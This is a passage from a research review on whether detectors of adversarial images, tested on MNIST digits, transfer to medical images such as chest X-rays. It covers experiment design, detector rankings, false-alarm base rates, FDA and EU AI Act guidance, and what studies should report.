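Comparing rankings of only a few detectors has a similar weakness, because the rankings can match by chance. Three detectors have six possible orders, so if the X-ray and digit rankings are unrelated, they will match one time in six. With four detectors they will match one time in 24, and with five, one time in 120. Researchers may also be tempted to accept a near match. With four detectors, three other orders differ from the digit ranking only by a swap of two neighbours, so an exact or near match will occur by chance four times in 24, or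 one in six.

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods, enough to make such coincidences unlikely, and found that the methods ranked differently on medical images than on ImageNet. Methods that use the classifier's features tended to do better on medical images, while methods that use its class probabilities did better on photographs. They suggest that medical images form tighter groups in the classifier's features because they have fewer classes and less variation. The standard deviation of pixel values was about 0.15 in two of their medical datasets and 0.23 in ImageNet. But they did not vary these properties separately, and they leave the cause to future research.

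### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would start from one set of medical images and change a single property. To test the effect of image size, researchers could take chest X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels and shrink copies to 28 by 28. MedMNIST already comes in both sizes. They would keep the patients, labels, classes and network design the same, and refit the detector for each version.

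Researchers cannot match both the change per pixel and the length of the perturbation across image sizes, because the same change per pixel gives a shorter perturbation on a smaller image. They would therefore need two tests on the small X-rays, one matching each measure. A further copy of each X-ray, shrunk to 28 pixels across and then enlarged to 224, would have as many pixels as the original but only the detail of the small version. The lengths in the table assume three colour channels.

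| X-ray | Budget | Maximum length | What a comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 224 pixels | 1/255 | 1.52 | |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 1/255 | 0.19 | Size, with equal change per pixel |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 8/255 | 1.52 | Size, with equal length |
| Shrunk, then enlarged to 224 | 1/255 | 1.52 | Loss of detail |

If detection is as good on the enlarged copy as on the original, that detector does not depend much on fine detail. The researchers could then return to the original X-rays and change another factor, such as by training the network from scratch, merging classes, changing 5% of the labels or testing on images from a scanner left out of training. They should train each network several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

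Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, in Bortsova and colleagues' study, pretraining had opposite effects on retinal photographs and tissue images. Testing every combination of eight factors with two settings each would take 256 experiments instead of nine, so researchers would have to choose the pairs of factors that seem most likely to interact.

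Shrinking the X-rays might also reduce the classifier's accuracy, so resolution and accuracy would change together. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) suggests that this need not be a serious problem. It reports that networks of the same design, trained on several medical datasets at image sizes from 32 to 512 pixels, lost little accuracy at the small sizes. That experiment measured only classification, and tasks that depend on fine detail would probably be affected more.

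Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran a similar experiment on digits at 14, 28 and 56 pixels, with the same network design and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Without a defence, the network was more robust on smaller digits in all but one case. With two simple purifiers, JPEG compression and a smoothing method, it tended to do better on larger digits at small budgets, but at 16/255 it did much better on the 14-pixel digits than on the 56-pixel ones under some attacks. On the 14-pixel digits, smoothing did more harm than the attack at every budget up to 8/255. So even when only image size changes, its effect depends on the budget and the defence. Pan and Zufelt kept the budget per pixel equal, so the possible length of the perturbation doubled each time the sides doubled.

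*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) analyzes the same question mathematically using "big MNIST", in which each pixel of a digit becomes a b by b block of identical pixels. It proves that the limit on robustness is the same for the enlarged digits if the allowed length of the perturbation also grows by a factor of b. Trained networks may still do worse than this limit, so the proof does not contradict Pan and Zufelt's results. An experiment in the paper compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have a similar number of values. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, which suggests that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

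*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) indicates that rankings can also depend on image size. The study trained 16 combinations of network and defence at each resolution and compared attacks that made the same average squared change per pixel. On one dataset, a MobileNet trained on attacked images was the most robust at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet trained in the same way was best at 256, and a third network with JPEG compression was best at 400. The study tested defended classifiers rather than detectors, and a search of arXiv found no study that tested a detector on the same medical images at both 28 and 224 pixels.

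## What a study must report to support a claim of transfer

Changing one property of the images at a time can show why a detector fails. A study that tests only whether a detector transfers can be simpler, but it must still report more than most published studies do. Researchers have offered advice on such tests since 2017, and regulators have recently begun to address attacks on medical AI.

### Advice from researchers

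After testing ten detection methods, Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers use the strongest known attacks, include attackers who know about the detector, report both detection and false alarm rates, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. Most of the papers they examined followed none of this advice.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector. If half the test images are attacked, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack while flagging 80% of clean images. Studies should always report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, so that readers can compare papers.

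Detectors that had been tested only on MNIST typically did not allow accurate classification on CIFAR-10, could not detect even FGSM there, or were weaker than the other defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable second test, but thought researchers might later need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Every paper used a single X-ray collection, and nine tested only one network design. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the classifier. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, but with few steps and small perturbation budgets.

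They then tested six classifiers of the same design, trained on different X-ray collections. Each classifier gave probabilities for 18 findings, such as pneumothorax. The attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps. The table shows the percentage of 5,120 X-rays from each test collection for which the classifier's most probable finding still matched the label.

| Trained on | NIH X-rays | CheXpert X-rays | PadChest X-rays |
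|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (ChestX-ray14) | 13.78 | 34.38 | 3.31 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 11.78 | 12.06 |
| MIMIC | 8.16 | 5.72 | 17.47 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 5.38 | 7.22 |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78 | 5.56 | 8.62 |

The classifier trained on NIH X-rays was the most robust on two collections but ranked fifth of six on PadChest. The ranking also depended on the measure. When Ghamizi and colleagues compared the three most probable findings with the labels, the same classifier fell from first to fourth on NIH X-rays.

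The results tables do not include unattacked X-rays, so some of the low scores may reflect ordinary errors. The three-finding measure is also unclear for an X-ray that shows only one disease, which has no second or third correct finding. In another test, accuracy for the most probable finding rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew. An attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change, so the attack had probably not found the best perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues suspected that 25 steps were too few.

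They recommend stating a realistic threat model, choosing a measure that suits the diagnostic task and considering how harmful each error would be. Confusing two diseases that often occur together may do less harm than confusing two that rarely do. When they aimed the attack at unlikely combinations, the NIH-trained classifier's accuracy on NIH X-rays fell from 13.78% to 2.69%. They tested classifiers rather than detectors, but a detector's performance could vary just as much from one X-ray collection to another.

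More recent papers also call for broader and more consistent tests. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) recommends adding attacks made with image generators, because standard gradient attacks may miss clinically relevant weaknesses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistent tests can distort results and create a false sense of security.

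### Regulators and standards

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance for companies that want to market devices containing AI. According to the National Law Review, the threats it lists include "model evasion", which covers inputs crafted to deceive a model. The guidance is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

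The FDA also updated its general guidance on device cybersecurity in 2026, although its recommendations are non-binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). The trade magazine 24x7 lists vulnerability and penetration testing among the tests the FDA recommends for devices. In March 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2026) announced that the FDA had recognised its report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists anomaly detection and input verification among the protections the FDA recommends. A company could add such protections and pass a penetration test without showing that its detector works on another hospital's images.

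The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found that the Act sets no measures or thresholds for robustness, and that the planned technical standards did not yet offer enough detail for particular uses. They compared two studies of medical classifiers that both measured robustness by the change in diagnostic AUC. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six attacks, while the other tested a tuberculosis classifier, trained on Chinese X-rays, on X-rays from a new patient population in the United States. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want every claim of robustness to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes. A study claiming that a detector transfers should also specify both.

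*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) goes further and calls for mandatory adversarial testing and standard benchmarks for medical AI.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many attacked images as clean ones, but a hospital would probably see far fewer attacks. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans are attacked. The table shows how a detector would perform at the rates Xu and colleagues measured for feature squeezing on digits or on photographs.

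| | Rates from digits | Rates from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| Detection rate | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| False alarm rate | 1.73% | 20.3% |
| True alarms | About 10 | About 10 |
| False alarms | About 173 | About 2,025 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The last row follows from

share of real alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of scans that are attacked, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. In a test set where half the images are attacked, the same formula gives 98% with the digit rates and 82% with the photograph rates. If staff needed five minutes to check each alarm, the digit rates would cost the hospital about 15 hours of work and the photograph rates about 170.

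AUC does not show how many clean scans a detector must flag to catch attacks. For example, two detectors could both have an AUC of 0.90 on a set of 9,990 clean scans and ten attacked ones. One might score nine attacked scans above every clean scan and the tenth below every clean scan, so it could catch nine attacks without a false alarm. The other might score 999 clean scans above every attacked scan and the rest below every attacked scan, so it could not catch any attack without first flagging those 999 clean scans.

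Even the 1% false alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner suggest would produce about 100 false alarms here. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. If a detector flags none of n independent clean images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Researchers would therefore need about 3,000 clean images without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

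### Evidence for each kind of transfer

The table sets out what researchers may change when they move from digits to medical images, and what they need to report.

| Claim | What they may change | What they need to report |
|---|---|---|
| Method transfer | The classifier, the detector and the threshold | Results with refitted scores: detection rates on both datasets at false alarm rates chosen in advance |
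| Ranking transfer | The same, for every detector in the comparison | The rank correlation between the datasets, with its uncertainty, under comparable attacks |
| Settings transfer | The classifier and the data from which the detector computes its scores | Detection and false alarm rates with thresholds and other settings fixed on digits |
| Weight transfer | The threshold, but none of the detector's learned weights | AUC with untouched weights, and both rates at the old threshold and any new one |

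A study that claims a detector's settings transfer should report whether it reused a fixed threshold or a rule for choosing one. A threshold set on digits, such as "flag scores above 0.1147", can be applied without new data, whereas a rule such as "flag scores above the 95th percentile of clean scores" needs clean medical images to set a new threshold. If the rule works, it is useful to a hospital, but it does not show that the digit threshold works on medical images.

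Ranking transfer needs a number that describes how similar two orders are. One common choice is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two datasets. The coefficient ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The six chest X-ray classifiers illustrate this, although they are not detectors. Between NIH and CheXpert X-rays, only two adjacent classifiers swap places, so ρ is 0.94. Between NIH and PadChest, ρ is only 0.31.

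If two rankings of six methods are unrelated, their correlation will be at least 0.94 in only 1 of 120 cases, but at least 0.31 in about 28% of cases. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from −0.7 to 0.9, which is too wide to show much about whether the rankings agree. With 24 methods, the interval would be about −0.1 to 0.6.

The scores are also uncertain. On NIH X-rays, the classifiers trained on PadChest, MIMIC and RSNA scored between 8.09% and 8.25%, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.75 points, so their order could easily change with another sample of X-rays. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the ranking by repeatedly resampling the patients and recalculating the ranks.

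### Other details to report

Several other details can change the meaning of a result, whichever kind of transfer a study claims.

- Give perturbation budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, together with the total length of the perturbation. Otherwise readers may not know which scale a budget uses or how large the whole perturbation is.
- Say how many images the test excluded and why. If an attack fools the classifier on 300 of 1,000 X-rays and the detector catches 290 of those, the detection rate is 97%, but it covers only the 300 X-rays that were easiest to attack.
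- Keep all images of a patient, and all attacked copies of an image, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the detector may recognise anatomy it has already seen.
- Include clean images from a hospital that supplied no training data. If its scanners raised the false alarm rate from 1.73% to 5%, the hospital in the example would have about 327 more false alarms.
- State what the attacker knows about the classifier and, separately, about the detector, since the second often decides whether the detector catches the attack.
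- Report the classifier's clean accuracy, with and without any purifier. When Xu and colleagues used their filter to clean images, it lowered clean accuracy from 99.5% to 99.4% on digits, but from 78.3% to 73.0% on photographs.
- Repeat the training and the attack, and show how much the results vary. A difference between two datasets may otherwise come from one unusually good or bad run.
- Name the datasets on which the method failed. If a useless detector has a one-in-five chance of looking good on any dataset, a team that tries six datasets has a 74% chance of at least one apparent success.

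### Applying the table to feature squeezing

The short note by Xu and colleagues, which supplied the rates for the false-alarm example, gives limited support for method transfer from digits to photographs. The refitted score still helped detect attacks on photographs. But the false alarm rates on the two datasets were very different, and the note does not report detection rates at the same false alarm rate, so it does not show how much detection got worse.

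The large difference between the two thresholds is evidence against settings transfer. A direct test would have applied the digit threshold to photographs and reported both rates. The note cannot support ranking transfer because it tests only one detector. Weight transfer does not apply because the filter has no learned weights.

Xu and colleagues state that their attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but does not adapt to feature squeezing, and that they attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They do not report the size of the perturbations or repeat the experiment with newly trained classifiers. They also do not say whether they kept the six attacked versions of each image in the same half of the data. Splitting these versions between the halves would matter little for feature squeezing, because they used one half only to choose a threshold, but it could inflate the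 results of a detector that learns from the images.

The note contains no medical images, so it supports no claim about them. Venkatesh and Steinbach tested medical images, but their evidence that the method transfers is also incomplete without detection and false alarm rates.

### Digits as an early screen

Digits are still worth testing on because they take relatively little computing time. Strong attacks can be slow even on small images. Xu and colleagues needed about two minutes per image for some Carlini-Wagner variants, or about 33 hours for 1,000 images. With small images and classifiers, a team can test more attacks and repeat its experiments. Researchers can also check their code against a long record of published results on digits.

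Screening on digits is useful only if detectors that work on medical images are more likely to pass than those that don't. Suppose a team has 50 new detectors, 10 of which would work on X-rays. If nine of those 10 pass the digit test, along with 20 of the other 40, the team has 29 detectors left to test on X-rays. It has avoided 21 X-ray tests and lost one good detector, and the share of good detectors has risen from 20% to 31%. But if half of the good detectors and half of the bad ones pass, the share stays at 20%, which is what the team would expect from choosing 25 detectors at random.

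For photographs, the 2017 results suggest that screening detectors on digits would have led to worse choices. Carlini and Wagner tested eight detectors against attackers who ignored the detector. Four clearly worked on digits, but all four did badly on CIFAR-10 photographs. The screen could have rejected dropout uncertainty, which did best on photographs. It might do better for X-rays, since kernel density, one of the four, later worked on several sets of medical images. No one seems to have measured how many good and bad detectors a digit test would pass for clinical use.

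The CT slices in OrganMNIST are as small as MNIST digits but show real anatomy, so saving computation is no reason to prefer digits. A team could easily test on both, using digits mainly to find programming errors and the small medical images to screen detectors for further testing. To check the screen, it could also test a random sample of the rejected detectors on full-size clinical images. If many of them worked, the screen would be discarding good detectors.
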